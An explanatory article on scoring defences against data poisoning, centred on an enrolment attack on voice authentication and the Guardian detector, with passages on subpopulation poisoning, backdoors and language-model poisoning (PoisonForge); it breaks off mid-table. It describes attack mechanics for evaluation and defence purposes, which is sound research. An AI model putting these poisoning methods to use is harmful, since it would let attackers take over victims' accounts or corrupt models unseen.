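# How to test defences against data poisoning when only a few user accounts are poisoned

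## How does an attacker poison a few accounts, and how is a defence scored?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds false or mislabelled examples, or alters existing ones, and the system learns the errors. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms, and describes a few cases that happened outside research. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to mistrain its spam filter so that it would let later malicious mail through.

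Some poisoning harms everyone who uses the system. One early attack on spam filters used spam full of words common in legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate messages too. NIST classifies this as availability poisoning, and operators can usually spot it because the system's ordinary performance figures drop. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data so that the system fails for chosen victims or inputs and works normally otherwise. A backdoor attack is similar, but it makes the system fail whenever an input carries a planted signal, such as a high-pitched tone in a recording.

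*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes all of these attacks with two quantities. Target damage is the harm to the inputs the attacker targets, and collateral damage is the harm to the rest. In an availability attack every input is a target, so collateral damage doesn't apply. In a targeted attack the target may be a single input, and the attacker wants collateral damage as close to zero as possible. The paper's own attack falls between these two and targets a whole group of similar inputs. Low collateral damage also helps hide the attack, because honest users have nothing to complain about. A defence therefore has to find the poisoned accounts, whose data the attacker has injected or replaced, among a far larger number of normal ones.

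### The enrolment attack

One example is voice authentication, where a customer logs in by speaking. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into three stages. In training, a neural network learns from many speakers to turn a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that embeddings of the same person's voice are close together and those of different people's voices are far apart. At enrolment, a new user supplies several recordings, from which the system computes and stores a reference called a voiceprint. At recognition, someone claims the account and speaks, and the system grants access if the new embedding is similar enough to the voiceprint.

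Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, simulate an attack on the enrolment stage. The user submits ten recordings. The attacker intercepts these, for instance through a flaw in the user's home router, and replaces five with recordings of his own voice. The service does not detect the swap and stores the average of all ten embeddings. That average is close enough to both voices that either person can log in. Because the victim can still log in, they have no reason to suspect an attack.

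Half is a good share to replace because the stored average is then equally similar to both voices. Systems of this kind commonly measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose, to simplify, that all the victim's recordings give one vector of length 1 and all the attacker's give another, with cosine *s* between them. If the attacker replaces five of the ten recordings, each voice has a cosine of √((1 + *s*)/2) with the stored average, which is 0.71 for unrelated voices (*s* = 0). If the attacker replaced only two, the victim would score 0.97 and the attacker 0.24, which would probably keep the attacker out.

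If the attacker can reach the training data, he can also poison it before the victims enrol. He labels his own recordings as those of randomly chosen training users. Training teaches the network to place recordings with the same label close together, so his embedding moves towards those of many other people. Li and colleagues compare the result to a master key. The victims at enrolment are new users who were not in the poisoned training set. This step is optional and doesn't always help. With the Deep Speaker voice model and LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings, the swap at enrolment alone let the attacker into 88.0% of the victims' accounts, compared with 93.2% when he had first poisoned 10% of the training accounts. With another voice model, VGG, the same step lowered his success rate from 88.5% to 79.5%.

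The swap is "poisoning" only in a loose sense. The attacker corrupts the reference that the system learns for one person, but the network does not change during enrolment, because retraining it for every new customer would take far too long. The idea came from face login. *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services* (Cole, Newman and Lin, 2021) mixed four or five photos of an attacker with four or five of the user, after which both could log in.

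Kamel and colleagues question how realistic the voice attack is, because it assumes access to the training pipeline and ten enrolment recordings, while real systems usually take one to three. Li and colleagues counted four for Amazon's Alexa and three for Apple's Siri. The objection has some force, since an attacker has nothing to mix if a service enrols people from a single recording. But it is much more relevant to how common the attack might be than to how a defence should be scored.

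### Four outcomes, four rates

The relevant part of a defence is the detector, which examines each account and labels it poisoned or normal. In Li and colleagues' design, a flag from their detector, Guardian, suspends the account's registration so that human experts can investigate. A wrong flag therefore delays an honest customer and takes up an expert's time, while a missed poisoned account leaves a stranger with a working login.

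A detector can catch a poisoned account, miss a poisoned account, wrongly flag a normal account, or correctly leave a normal account alone. The table shows how often each of these four outcomes occurs when a hypothetical detector checks 1,000 accounts, 50 of which are poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned accounts | 40 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 50 |
| Normal accounts | 38 (wrongly flagged) | 912 (rightly left alone) | 950 |
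| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The usual rates are all ratios of numbers in this table:

- Overall accuracy = (caught + rightly left alone) / all accounts = 952 / 1,000 = 95.2%
- Recall = caught / all poisoned accounts = 40 / 50 = 80%
- False positive rate = wrongly flagged / all normal accounts = 38 / 950 = 4%
- Precision = caught / all flagged accounts = 40 / 78 = 51%

These measures differ mainly in their denominators. Recall, sometimes called the true positive rate, is calculated only from the poisoned accounts, and the false positive rate only from the normal ones. In the table, a false positive rate of 4% means that the detector flagged 38 of the 950 normal accounts. Those 38 make up 49% of its 78 flags, although readers often take the rate to mean that only 4% of flags are wrong. Overall accuracy covers all accounts, but 912 of the 952 correct verdicts are normal accounts that the detector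 left alone, and a detector that flagged nobody would still score 95.0%.

Papers report different rates, which makes their results hard to compare. Li and colleagues give accuracy, recall and false positive rate. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival defence, gives precision, recall and F1. F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low, and it would be 0.625 for the table above. Recall is the only rate that both papers report.

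The word "accuracy" is also ambiguous, because it can describe how well the attacked voice model recognises speakers or how well a detector sorts accounts. Li and colleagues use the same column heading for both: 0.982 for a Deep Speaker model with 5% of its training accounts poisoned, and 0.944 for Guardian's sorting of accounts. The 0.982 would be the same without a defence. Attack success rate differs from both kinds of accuracy. It is the fraction of the attacker's attempts that achieve their goal, such as the 88.0% of accounts that opened to the wrong voice.

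### Five per cent of what?

"We poisoned 5%" can mean at least three things. Suppose 1,000 accounts hold ten recordings each, and an attacker replaces five recordings in each of 50 accounts. The poisoned share of accounts, written π, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The poisoned share of files within each victim's account is five in ten, or 50%. The poisoned share of all data is 250 recordings in 10,000, or 2.5%. When every account holds the same number of files, the poisoned share of all data is the product of the other two shares.

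Specialists do confuse the share of accounts attacked with the share of recordings replaced in each account. Mohammadi and colleagues write that Guardian assumes an attacker who has compromised up to 50% of the training data, and they present their own 5% as far more realistic. But Li and colleagues tested Guardian with 5% and 10% of accounts attacked, and the 50% is the share of recordings replaced inside each victim's account. Mohammadi and colleagues also replace half the recordings in 5% of accounts, though they make the test harder by adding a backdoor attack on a further 5% of accounts. Li and colleagues' wording invited the mistake, since they write of the case where "5% of the training data has been poisoned" when they mean 5% of the accounts. The survey by Kamel and colleagues lists the attack more clearly, as 10% in training and 50% at enrolment.

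In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), the attacker poisons 20% of the speech segments of a few selected speakers. If those speakers made up 5% of all speakers and everyone had the same number of segments, only 1% of all segments would be poisoned.

Both fractions affect how hard detection is. The share of accounts that are poisoned determines how rare they are among normal ones, while the share of poisoned data within an account determines how much evidence there is to detect. A detector that works when half of a victim's files are foreign may well fail when only one in ten is.

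### From recordings to a verdict on the account

The account is the natural thing to count because it is what the attacker gains, the service suspends and a reviewer has to examine. Counting accounts also makes technical sense, because each of the attacker's recordings is an ordinary recording of a human voice, with no added noise or other trace of tampering. A recording is suspicious only next to recordings of somebody else in the same account.

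Guardian therefore processes recordings in pairs. It interleaves the embeddings of two recordings from one account, 512 numbers each, in a 32-by-32 grid, and a neural network uses the grid to estimate the probability that the account is under attack. One pair is not enough, because both recordings may contain the same voice even when the account is poisoned. If five of an account's ten recordings are foreign, 20 of the 45 possible pairs (44%) contain only one voice. Guardian draws ten random pairs, which give ten probabilities for each account. It then finds the 11 training accounts with the most similar probabilities and gives the new account the label that most of them have. In the tests by Li and colleagues, using ten pairs instead of one raised recall from 0.458 to 0.952 and also lowered the false positive rate.

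Mohammadi and colleagues also feed pairs of recordings to their network and label the account by majority vote. A majority vote over single recordings would suit this attack poorly, because even if every recording were classified correctly, the vote would tie at five foreign and five genuine.

Another possible rule is to flag an account as soon as any one of its files looks wrong. That catches more poisoned accounts, but even a low false positive rate per file can become a high one per account. For example, if the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal files, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 9.6% of normal accounts with ten files each.

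Research on insider threats, employees who misuse their access, also deals with a few bad users among many, and its scores depend heavily on the unit counted. *AnyThreat* (2018) counts a threat as caught if the detector flags at least one of its behaviours, but counts false alarms behaviour by behaviour. This suits an investigator who needs only one lead. However, the catches and false alarms are then in different units and cannot go into one table like the one above. *Image-based Insider Threat Detection via Geometric Transformation* (2021) scores one detector both per instance and per user, and every figure differs between the two.

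Whether a score appears to work at all can depend on whether days are compared across all users or only within the same user. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) measures how often a day with an incident gets a higher score than a normal day, where chance would give 0.5. A score built only on users' profiles reaches 0.464 when days are compared across all users, but the same predictions reach 0.523 when days are compared only within the same user. In the comparison across all users, 99.53% of the pairs are between days of different people.

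## Why does the attacked model's accuracy hardly change?

An operator normally checks a model by measuring how often it is right on test cases with known answers. This accuracy is an average over all cases, so it hardly changes even if the model fails on every case in a small group.

### How far accuracy can fall

Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy only on a group that makes up a fraction β of the test cases. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on that group before the attack, *a*′ its accuracy on the group afterwards, and *r* its accuracy on the other test cases, which stays the same.

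- Accuracy before the attack = β*a* + (1 − β)*r*
- Accuracy after the attack = β*a*′ + (1 − β)*r*
- Fall in accuracy = β(*a* − *a*′)

Since *a*′ cannot be lower than zero, overall accuracy falls by at most β*a*. If a group makes up 2% of cases and the model got 90% of them right before the attack, the worst possible attack lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

The bound assumes that the attack affects nobody outside the group. If accuracy on everyone else falls by *c*, overall accuracy falls by a further (1 − β)*c*, which is nearly *c* because β is small. Jagielski and colleagues measured this collateral damage in attacks on a network that classifies faces by gender. The five worst-affected groups each had, on average, about 38 of the 7,000 training photos. Accuracy fell by an average of 38.5 points on these groups and by 2.9 points on everyone else. If the groups are as rare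 in the test as in training, they account for only about 0.2 points of the overall fall, so nearly all of the fall an operator could have noticed came from outside the targeted groups. Collateral damage was smaller in the other experiments, for example about half a point or less on film reviews.

### The truck experiment

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, gives the bound in the simpler form β and illustrates it with a network that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data are about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are of cars and 2.7% are of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the data) as cars and trained the network three times. On average, the poisoned networks classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, but overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

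The figure of 0.5% understates the attack. The training data contained only about 182 trucks, so Dahme had mislabelled 26% of them. The result also rests on few test cases. A related run's success rate of 94.87% is consistent with 37 of 39 trucks, and the 95.7% is consistent with 112 of 117, which would be three runs on the same 39 trucks. A 95% confidence interval for 37 out of 39 is about 83% to 99%, which is wide, but even at the low end the network got most trucks wrong.

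Other numbers are harder to explain. In the 2% setting, Dahme lists 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training data contained. If every training truck was labelled "car", the network had no correctly labelled trucks to learn from, yet the attack succeeded exactly as often as it did with 48 changed labels.

The constant accuracy is also odd. If the clean network recognised all trucks, failing to recognise 95.7% of them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not fall at all. Dahme calls a loss of this size smaller than the variation between training runs, but does not report that variation. Perhaps the clean network was already bad at recognising trucks. A network that labelled every vehicle a car would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points less than this one. Dahme reports that the clean network mistook approximately 0% of trucks for cars, but not how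 many it recognised as trucks. The bound follows from arithmetic and does not depend on this experiment, but the experiment is weak evidence of how few labels an attacker needs.

### The attacked voice models

Li and colleagues report accuracy and attack success for two voice models. They used LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb, a larger collection that includes noisy recordings. In every row of the table, the attacker also replaced half of each victim's recordings at enrolment.

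| Voice model | Test data | Accounts poisoned in training | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speaker | LibriSpeech | 0% | 0.985 | 0.880 |
| Deep Speaker | LibriSpeech | 5% | 0.982 | 0.895 |
| Deep Speaker | LibriSpeech | 10% | 0.983 | 0.932 |
| Deep Speaker | VoxCeleb | 0% | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Deep Speaker | VoxCeleb | 5% | 0.874 | 0.953 |
| VGG | LibriSpeech | 0% | 0.989 | 0.885 |
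| VGG | LibriSpeech | 5% | 0.988 | 0.880 |
| VGG | LibriSpeech | 10% | 0.986 | 0.795 |
| VGG | VoxCeleb | 0% | 0.968 | 0.997 |
| VGG | VoxCeleb | 5% | 0.960 | 0.995 |

Accuracy never falls by more than 0.8 points. Deep Speaker on LibriSpeech scores slightly higher with 10% of accounts poisoned than with 5%. An unpoisoned Deep Speaker is more than ten points less accurate on VoxCeleb than on LibriSpeech, so an operator would be unlikely to take a change of 0.3 points as a sign of tampering.

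For this attack, β is effectively zero. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on speakers who were not in the training data, so the test included none of the accounts poisoned in training. The swap at enrolment doesn't change the network, and the system fails only when the attacker speaks into a victim's account, which is not part of an ordinary accuracy test. The small changes in the table are therefore side effects of the poisoning or chance.

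The swap alone succeeded in 88.0% to 99.7% of cases. When the training data was also poisoned, the success rate rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three. If the operator removed every poisoned account from the training data, the attacker would still get in about as often.

### When the victims are a natural group

Jagielski and colleagues devised the subpopulation attack, which targets a whole group. The attacker defines the group by recorded attributes, such as a combination of race, gender and education, or lets an algorithm cluster similar examples. He then adds real examples from the group to the training data with a wrong label. The trained model fails on group members he has never seen, so he doesn't have to change anything once it is in use. In one experiment, adding 126 mislabelled images to a training set of 25,000 produced an error rate of 74% on one group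 of images. In another, the attack reduced an income-prediction model's accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% on Black women whose education ended with high school.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no learning algorithm can withstand such an attack. They assume two possible labels and data made up of *k* separate groups. The algorithm knows which group each example belongs to and gives each whole group whichever label is more common in it. The attacker adds a copy of every example in the smallest group, with the opposite label.

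The algorithm now has equal numbers of both labels. It would have exactly the same data if the added labels were true and the original ones false, so the data doesn't show which labels are correct. One more false example gives the attacker the majority. The smallest of *k* groups can contain at most *n*/*k* of the *n* training examples, so the attacker needs at most *n*/*k* copies to create a tie, and often far fewer. If there are 1,000 training examples and the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 false examples are enough with a probability of more than 99%.

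In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem from the smallest group to any group. They argue that large networks come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions because they memorise rare cases. In their experiments with two false labels for every true one, the attack did 22% to 89% more damage to the largest models than to the smallest, depending on the dataset, although the smallest groups often resisted it.

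NIST cites the impossibility theorem in its warning that targeted poisoning is very hard to defend against, but the theorem has limits. Jagielski and colleagues point out that real algorithms don't always treat a group as a unit. In their experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many false examples as group members. The theorem also covers only automatic defences. People who check a carefully labelled set of examples can find out which labels are true, as long as they know which groups to check.

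The automatic defences that Jagielski and colleagues tried still did poorly. One of them, activation clustering, sorts training examples by the network's internal response to them and discards suspicious clusters. On the face data it found every poisoned photo, but it discarded 25.7% of the training set. The damage to the targeted group fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points, and accuracy on everyone else dropped by 3.8 points.

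The enrolment attack on voice accounts creates a similar tie, with five recordings of each voice. No rule can reliably identify the customer's voice from the recordings alone. However, a detector only has to establish that there are two voices, and the theorem does not show that this is impossible.

### What accuracy by group can reveal

One remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each group. If the clean network in the truck experiment did recognise trucks, a separate score for trucks would have exposed the attack. But this score is reliable only if the test labels are correct. Dahme assumes an attacker who can edit the label files, and such an attacker could also relabel the test trucks as cars, so that the network's wrong answers would count as correct.

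Dahme expects scores for each class to catch mislabelling but not backdoors. This is true of backdoors that work as intended, because a normal test contains no inputs with the planted signal. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing worked in 96.7% to 100% of cases, yet macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is, often stayed close to its normal level. A separate score for trucks would have revealed Dahme's own backdoor, however, because it did not work as intended. Dahme added a white square to the spectrograms, or sound images, of the mislabelled trucks, but the network called 94.87% of trucks cars with or without the square.

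To detect an attack that targets one task, the operator has to test that task. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes attacks on language models that planted biased content in answers to one kind of request. On average, the content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other requests, so a test without the targeted task would reveal almost none of it.

An operator also has to know which groups to measure, and an attacker can choose one that matches no recorded attribute. In the income data, Jagielski and colleagues did more damage to groups found by clustering than to groups defined by race, gender and education. When they added twice as many false examples as a group had members, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 36.7 points of accuracy, compared with 19.5 for the five worst-hit groups defined by those attributes. Some clusters in the face photos had no exact description. One consisted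 mostly of older white men but included a few other people.

Medical AI research faces the same problem without an attacker. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) suggests having people review a model's errors for patterns, or having an algorithm search for clusters on which the model does badly. The algorithm can miss an important group if the features it uses do not separate that group from the rest.

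Searching many groups also produces false alarms, since some will score badly by chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore compares each group with all other cases and requires stronger evidence the more groups it compares. This makes small groups hard to judge. Suppose an operator checks 100 groups, and one has 40 test cases and a normal accuracy of 87%. If the operator checked only that group, a fall of about 10 points would be significant at the usual 5% level. With the correction for 100 comparisons, the fall has to be roughly 19 points.

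Even a separate accuracy score for every account would not help detect the enrolment attack. The victim can still log in, so a test with the victim's voice shows nothing wrong. A test with strangers' voices would probably show nothing wrong either, because the attacker is the only stranger the account accepts. The operator would have to test the attacker's voice, but any samples of it on file are stored under a victim's name.

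## How can a detector be 95% accurate and still miss most poisoned accounts?

A detector's accuracy is also an average over accounts. If 5% of the accounts are poisoned, its accuracy depends almost entirely on how it classifies the other 95%.

### The accuracy formula

A fraction π of all accounts are poisoned, and the detector labels some of them correctly, in proportion to its recall. The remaining 1 − π are normal, and the detector labels them all correctly except the ones it wrongly flags. Therefore:

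- Accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate)

When 5% of accounts are poisoned (π = 0.05), recall has only a twentieth of the weight in accuracy. The flag-nobody baseline, a detector that labels every account normal, has zero recall and a zero false positive rate, so its accuracy is 1 − π, or 0.95.

When π = 5%, a detector with an accuracy of exactly 0.95 can have any recall. Setting accuracy to 0.95 in the formula gives recall = 19 × false positive rate. The flag-nobody baseline satisfies this equation, and so does a detector that catches every poisoned account and wrongly flags 5.3% of the normal ones. Accuracy guarantees a high recall only when it is very high itself. Missed accounts alone lower accuracy by π × (1 − recall), so at π = 5% a detector must be 99% accurate to guarantee a recall of at least 80%.

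The formula also shows that a detector is more accurate than the baseline only if it catches more poisoned accounts than it wrongly flags normal ones. This means that recall divided by the false positive rate must exceed (1 − π)/π, which is 19 when 5% of accounts are poisoned. A detector that flags only a few obvious cases can easily meet this condition, while one that finds nearly every poisoned account may not, because it may also flag too many normal ones.

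*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. A model that finds 80 of the 100 and raises 495 false alarms is 94.9% accurate. A rule that never reports a positive is 99.0% accurate.

Real systems produce such results too. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (2026) evaluates models that use a home's electricity consumption to infer which appliances are on. Two of them never detected a running microwave, yet both were 99.6% accurate, because microwaves are rarely on. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector that was 97.2% accurate on a collection in which 2% of the sounds were coughs. A detector that never reported a cough would have been 98% accurate.

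The problem is common in computer security. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least partly. They also tested detectors of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones. In one version, the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores and the harmless ones from Google's, so a detector could partly rely on an app's origin. When all the apps came from Google's store, one detector's recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, but its accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980.

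### How the voice study tested Guardian

Li and colleagues used ten recordings from each of the 2,484 speakers in LibriSpeech. They trained ten Deep Speaker voice models on half of the speakers and used the other half to simulate new customers and attackers. Each model had different starting weights and a different set of attacked accounts, which made up either 5% or 10% of the accounts. The first version of the study, published in September 2022, also used VCTK, a collection of 108 speakers. The July 2023 revision added tests on VoxCeleb and reported false positive rates.

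The researchers first looked for a simple difference between poisoned and normal accounts. They plotted the embeddings of 11,160 recordings from 1,116 users with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. Recordings from the two kinds of account were thoroughly mixed, so the researchers trained a neural network to find a less obvious difference.

Guardian takes embeddings of two recordings from one account, rescales their values to between 0 and 255, and arranges them in a grid whose rows alternate between the two. The network slides small filters over the grid, four cells by four in one layer and three by three in the next. Each filter covers neighbouring rows, so it compares the same part of both embeddings. Two further layers produce the probability of an attack.

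During training, Li and colleagues know which recordings are the attacker's, so every pair they take from a poisoned account contains one recording from the attacker and one from the victim. They don't know this for a new customer, so Guardian uses ten random pairs and a nearest-neighbour vote among 11 training accounts. Training takes about 25 minutes and a check takes 3.3 seconds. Because training happens in house, an attacker cannot poison Guardian by registering accounts.

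Comparing recordings seems essential. When Li and colleagues gave the network single embeddings instead of pairs, recall dropped from 0.952 to 0.350 and accuracy from 0.944 to 0.663.

### Five results side by side

The table below compares Guardian with a version trained on the original mix of accounts, where poisoned ones were rare. It also shows Guardian's results against cloned voices, which are synthetic imitations of the victim. Li and colleagues place DeepSonar, an existing detector of synthetic speech, in front of Guardian. The DeepSonar row shows its results against the ordinary attack, in which the attacker uses his real voice. The last column is the accuracy the formula gives when 5% of accounts are poisoned.

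| Detector and attack | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, trained without rebalancing | 0.960 | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.958 |
| Guardian, cloned voices | 0.953 | 0.136 | 0.005 | 0.952 |
| Flag nobody | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Guardian | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.057 | 0.943 |
| DeepSonar, real voices | 0.891 | 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.891 |

The best detector ranks fourth by accuracy, below one that does nothing. The two most accurate detectors miss 73% and 86% of poisoned accounts.

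Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether it is a missed attack or a delayed customer. Among 1,000 accounts, 50 of them poisoned, Guardian misses about 2 poisoned accounts and wrongly flags 54 normal ones, for a total of 56 mistakes. Without rebalanced training, it misses 37 and wrongly flags 6, for a total of 43. Flagging no accounts at all would result in 50 mistakes.

When 10% of accounts are poisoned, a detector that flags nobody is only 90% accurate. In the first version of the study, Guardian's accuracy at this level was 0.939, well above that baseline, whereas at 5% it had only matched the baseline. Yet it found a smaller share of the poisoned accounts at 10% than at 5% (recall of 0.910 compared with 0.953).

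### Checking the numbers

All but one of the reported accuracies agree with the formula if rounding is taken into account. The exception is the version without rebalancing, where the reported figure is 0.002 too high for a share of exactly 5%. Baygin and colleagues show how to solve the formula for the share itself:

- π = (accuracy − specificity) / (recall − specificity), where specificity is 1 − false positive rate

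For that row, the result is between 4.5% and 4.8%, depending on how the figures were rounded. Li and colleagues give the ratio of poisoned to normal accounts as 1:20, which means that one account in 21, or 4.8%, is poisoned. They probably used "5%" loosely, which would explain the small difference.

The same check doesn't work for Guardian's main result, because its recall (0.952) and specificity (0.943) are so similar that its accuracy would be about 0.94 whether 5% or 20% of the accounts were poisoned.

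Two accuracy figures in the first version of the study are impossible under the formula. The study gave the accuracy without rebalancing as 0.986, with the same recall of 0.266. But if 5% of accounts are poisoned, a detector that misses 73.4% of them gets at least 3.7% of all accounts wrong. Its accuracy cannot exceed 0.963, even if it never flags a normal account. For cloned voices, the study gave an accuracy of 0.967 with a recall of 0.124, but the maximum at that recall is 0.956. The revised figures for both are possible.

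*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) turns this kind of check into formal tests for 20 common measures and provides free software to run them. A failed test proves that either the scores or the assumed experimental set-up is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

### Why rebalanced training raised recall

In each attacked voice model, only about one account in twenty is poisoned. A network trained on one model's accounts has few poisoned examples to learn from and can keep its error rate low by labelling nearly every account normal. Li and colleagues therefore combined the poisoned accounts from four voice models, each with different victims, with normal accounts, which raised the ratio of poisoned to normal training accounts from 1:20 to 1:5. They found that the two groups did not need to be equal in size.

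*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann and Klar, 2024) gives the mathematics behind this. Suppose a fraction π of accounts are poisoned, and a poisoned account is δ times as likely as a normal one to show some piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an account showing this evidence is poisoned are δ × π/(1 − π). A detector that flags accounts with a probability above one half flags this one only if the odds are greater than 1, so δ must be greater than (1 − π)/π. This means δ must be more than 20 when there is one poisoned account for every 20 normal ones, but only more than 5 when there is one for every 5.

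Suppose an account's recordings look moderately suspicious, with δ = 10. A detector trained on a 1:20 mix estimates a 33% probability that the account is poisoned and does not flag it. A detector trained on a 1:5 mix estimates 67% and flags it. Both estimates are correct for their training mix. The nearest-neighbour step has a similar bias, because six of the 11 neighbours must be poisoned and poisoned neighbours are scarce when few training accounts are poisoned.

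Rebalancing also raised the false positive rate from 0.006 to 0.057. In a group of 1,000 accounts, Guardian now catches about 34 more poisoned accounts but wrongly flags 48 more normal ones. Its predicted probabilities no longer match the real mix either, because it learned from data in which poisoning is much more common.

A rough calculation suggests that rebalancing made Guardian better at telling poisoned accounts from normal ones, and not just quicker to flag accounts, which an operator could achieve by lowering the original version's threshold. If the scores of poisoned and normal accounts follow bell curves of equal width, the results put the centres of the two curves 1.9 standard deviations apart without rebalancing and 3.2 apart with it. At a false positive rate of 0.057, the original version would then have caught about 62% of poisoned accounts, compared with 95% for the rebalanced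 one. Perhaps the network learned more about what poisoning looks like from the larger number of different victims. The assumption about bell curves may be wrong, though, and the study does not include a plot of recall against the false positive rate, which would settle the question.

A rival group's results also suggest that the mix of attacked and normal accounts matters. In *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Guardian and trained it on data in which they had labelled 5% of accounts as attacked. They present the resulting recall of 0.36 as a weakness of Guardian, but they seem to have tested it without the rebalancing that is part of its design. Li and colleagues had themselves found a recall of only 0.266 without rebalancing.

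Mohammadi and colleagues then corrected the imbalance in the nearest-neighbour step with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. Recall rose from 0.36 to 0.48 while accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.77, which they rightly regard as an improvement.

Their accuracies are puzzling, however. A detector's accuracy, recall and F1 together also determine the poisoned share:

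- π = (1 − accuracy) × F1 / (2 × recall × (1 − F1))

Mohammadi and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.50 for the rebuilt Guardian. Together, these figures imply that about 25% of the test accounts were poisoned, but the paper gives the share as 5%. The figures for their own detector with SMOTE imply a share of about 42%. Artificial accounts created by SMOTE may have ended up in the test set, or the researchers may have calculated F1 in some other way. The recall figures could still be right, since recall does not depend on the share of poisoned accounts.

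### Similar, noisy and cloned voices

The main result is an average over randomly chosen pairs of attackers and victims. In the first version of the study, Li and colleagues found almost the same recall for attackers of the victim's gender (0.967) as for attackers of a different gender (0.976). They concluded that an attacker gains nothing by sounding like the victim, but two people of the same gender can have very different voices. In the revised study, Guardian caught only 27% of the poisoned accounts in one test with very similar voices and 60% in another.

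This weakness is serious but unsurprising, because the detector looks for two voices in one account. If very similar pairs are rare among random ones, they barely affect average recall, just as the few poisoned accounts barely affect accuracy. But a real attacker who can choose among many accounts could look for people who sound like him, and then the lower figures would be the relevant ones.

Recording quality also matters. On the noisier VoxCeleb data, Guardian's recall was 0.831 and its false positive rate was 0.135. It missed three and a half times as many poisoned accounts as it did on LibriSpeech, and wrongly flagged more than twice as many normal ones. With 5% of accounts poisoned, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.863, compared with 0.95 for flagging nobody.

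On VCTK, by contrast, Guardian was more accurate than on LibriSpeech, the collection it was trained on (0.961 compared with 0.944), but its recall fell from 0.952 to 0.800. By the formula, its false positive rate must have fallen to about 0.03, which affected accuracy more than the extra missed accounts did. The lower recall makes the result less impressive than Li and colleagues suggest when they call it exciting evidence that Guardian works on new data. The test was also small, with only about five poisoned accounts (5% of 108 speakers).

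To test Guardian against cloned voices, Li and colleagues used a public program that imitates a voice from a sample. They replaced five of the ten recordings in 5% of accounts with imitations of the victim. Guardian caught only 13.6% of these accounts, because it looks for a second speaker and a good imitation sounds like the same person. Its accuracy was still higher than in the main test, at 0.953, because it also flagged fewer normal accounts.

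DeepSonar, which looks for signs of synthetic speech in the activity of the voice model's artificial neurons, has the opposite strengths. It caught 93.9% of the accounts poisoned with cloned voices, but only 5% of those poisoned with real ones. It also flagged 6.5% of normal accounts, so it did slightly worse against the real-voice attack than flagging accounts at random would have.

A service would need both detectors, and if their errors are independent, together they would wrongly flag about 12% of normal accounts. Against the real-voice attack, the combined system would be about 88.5% accurate, less than Guardian alone and far less than flagging nobody. But it would be the only one of these systems able to catch most poisoned accounts whichever method the attacker used.

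### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation

Researchers have proposed several single numbers to replace accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it is what accuracy would be if half the accounts were poisoned. F1 can be calculated directly from counts:

- F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels when both are written as 0 and 1. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If γ is the fraction of all accounts that the detector flags, then:

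- MCC = (recall − false positive rate) × √(π(1 − π) / (γ(1 − γ)))

The next table gives all three for the results above, with 5% of accounts poisoned.

| Detector and attack | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.944 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
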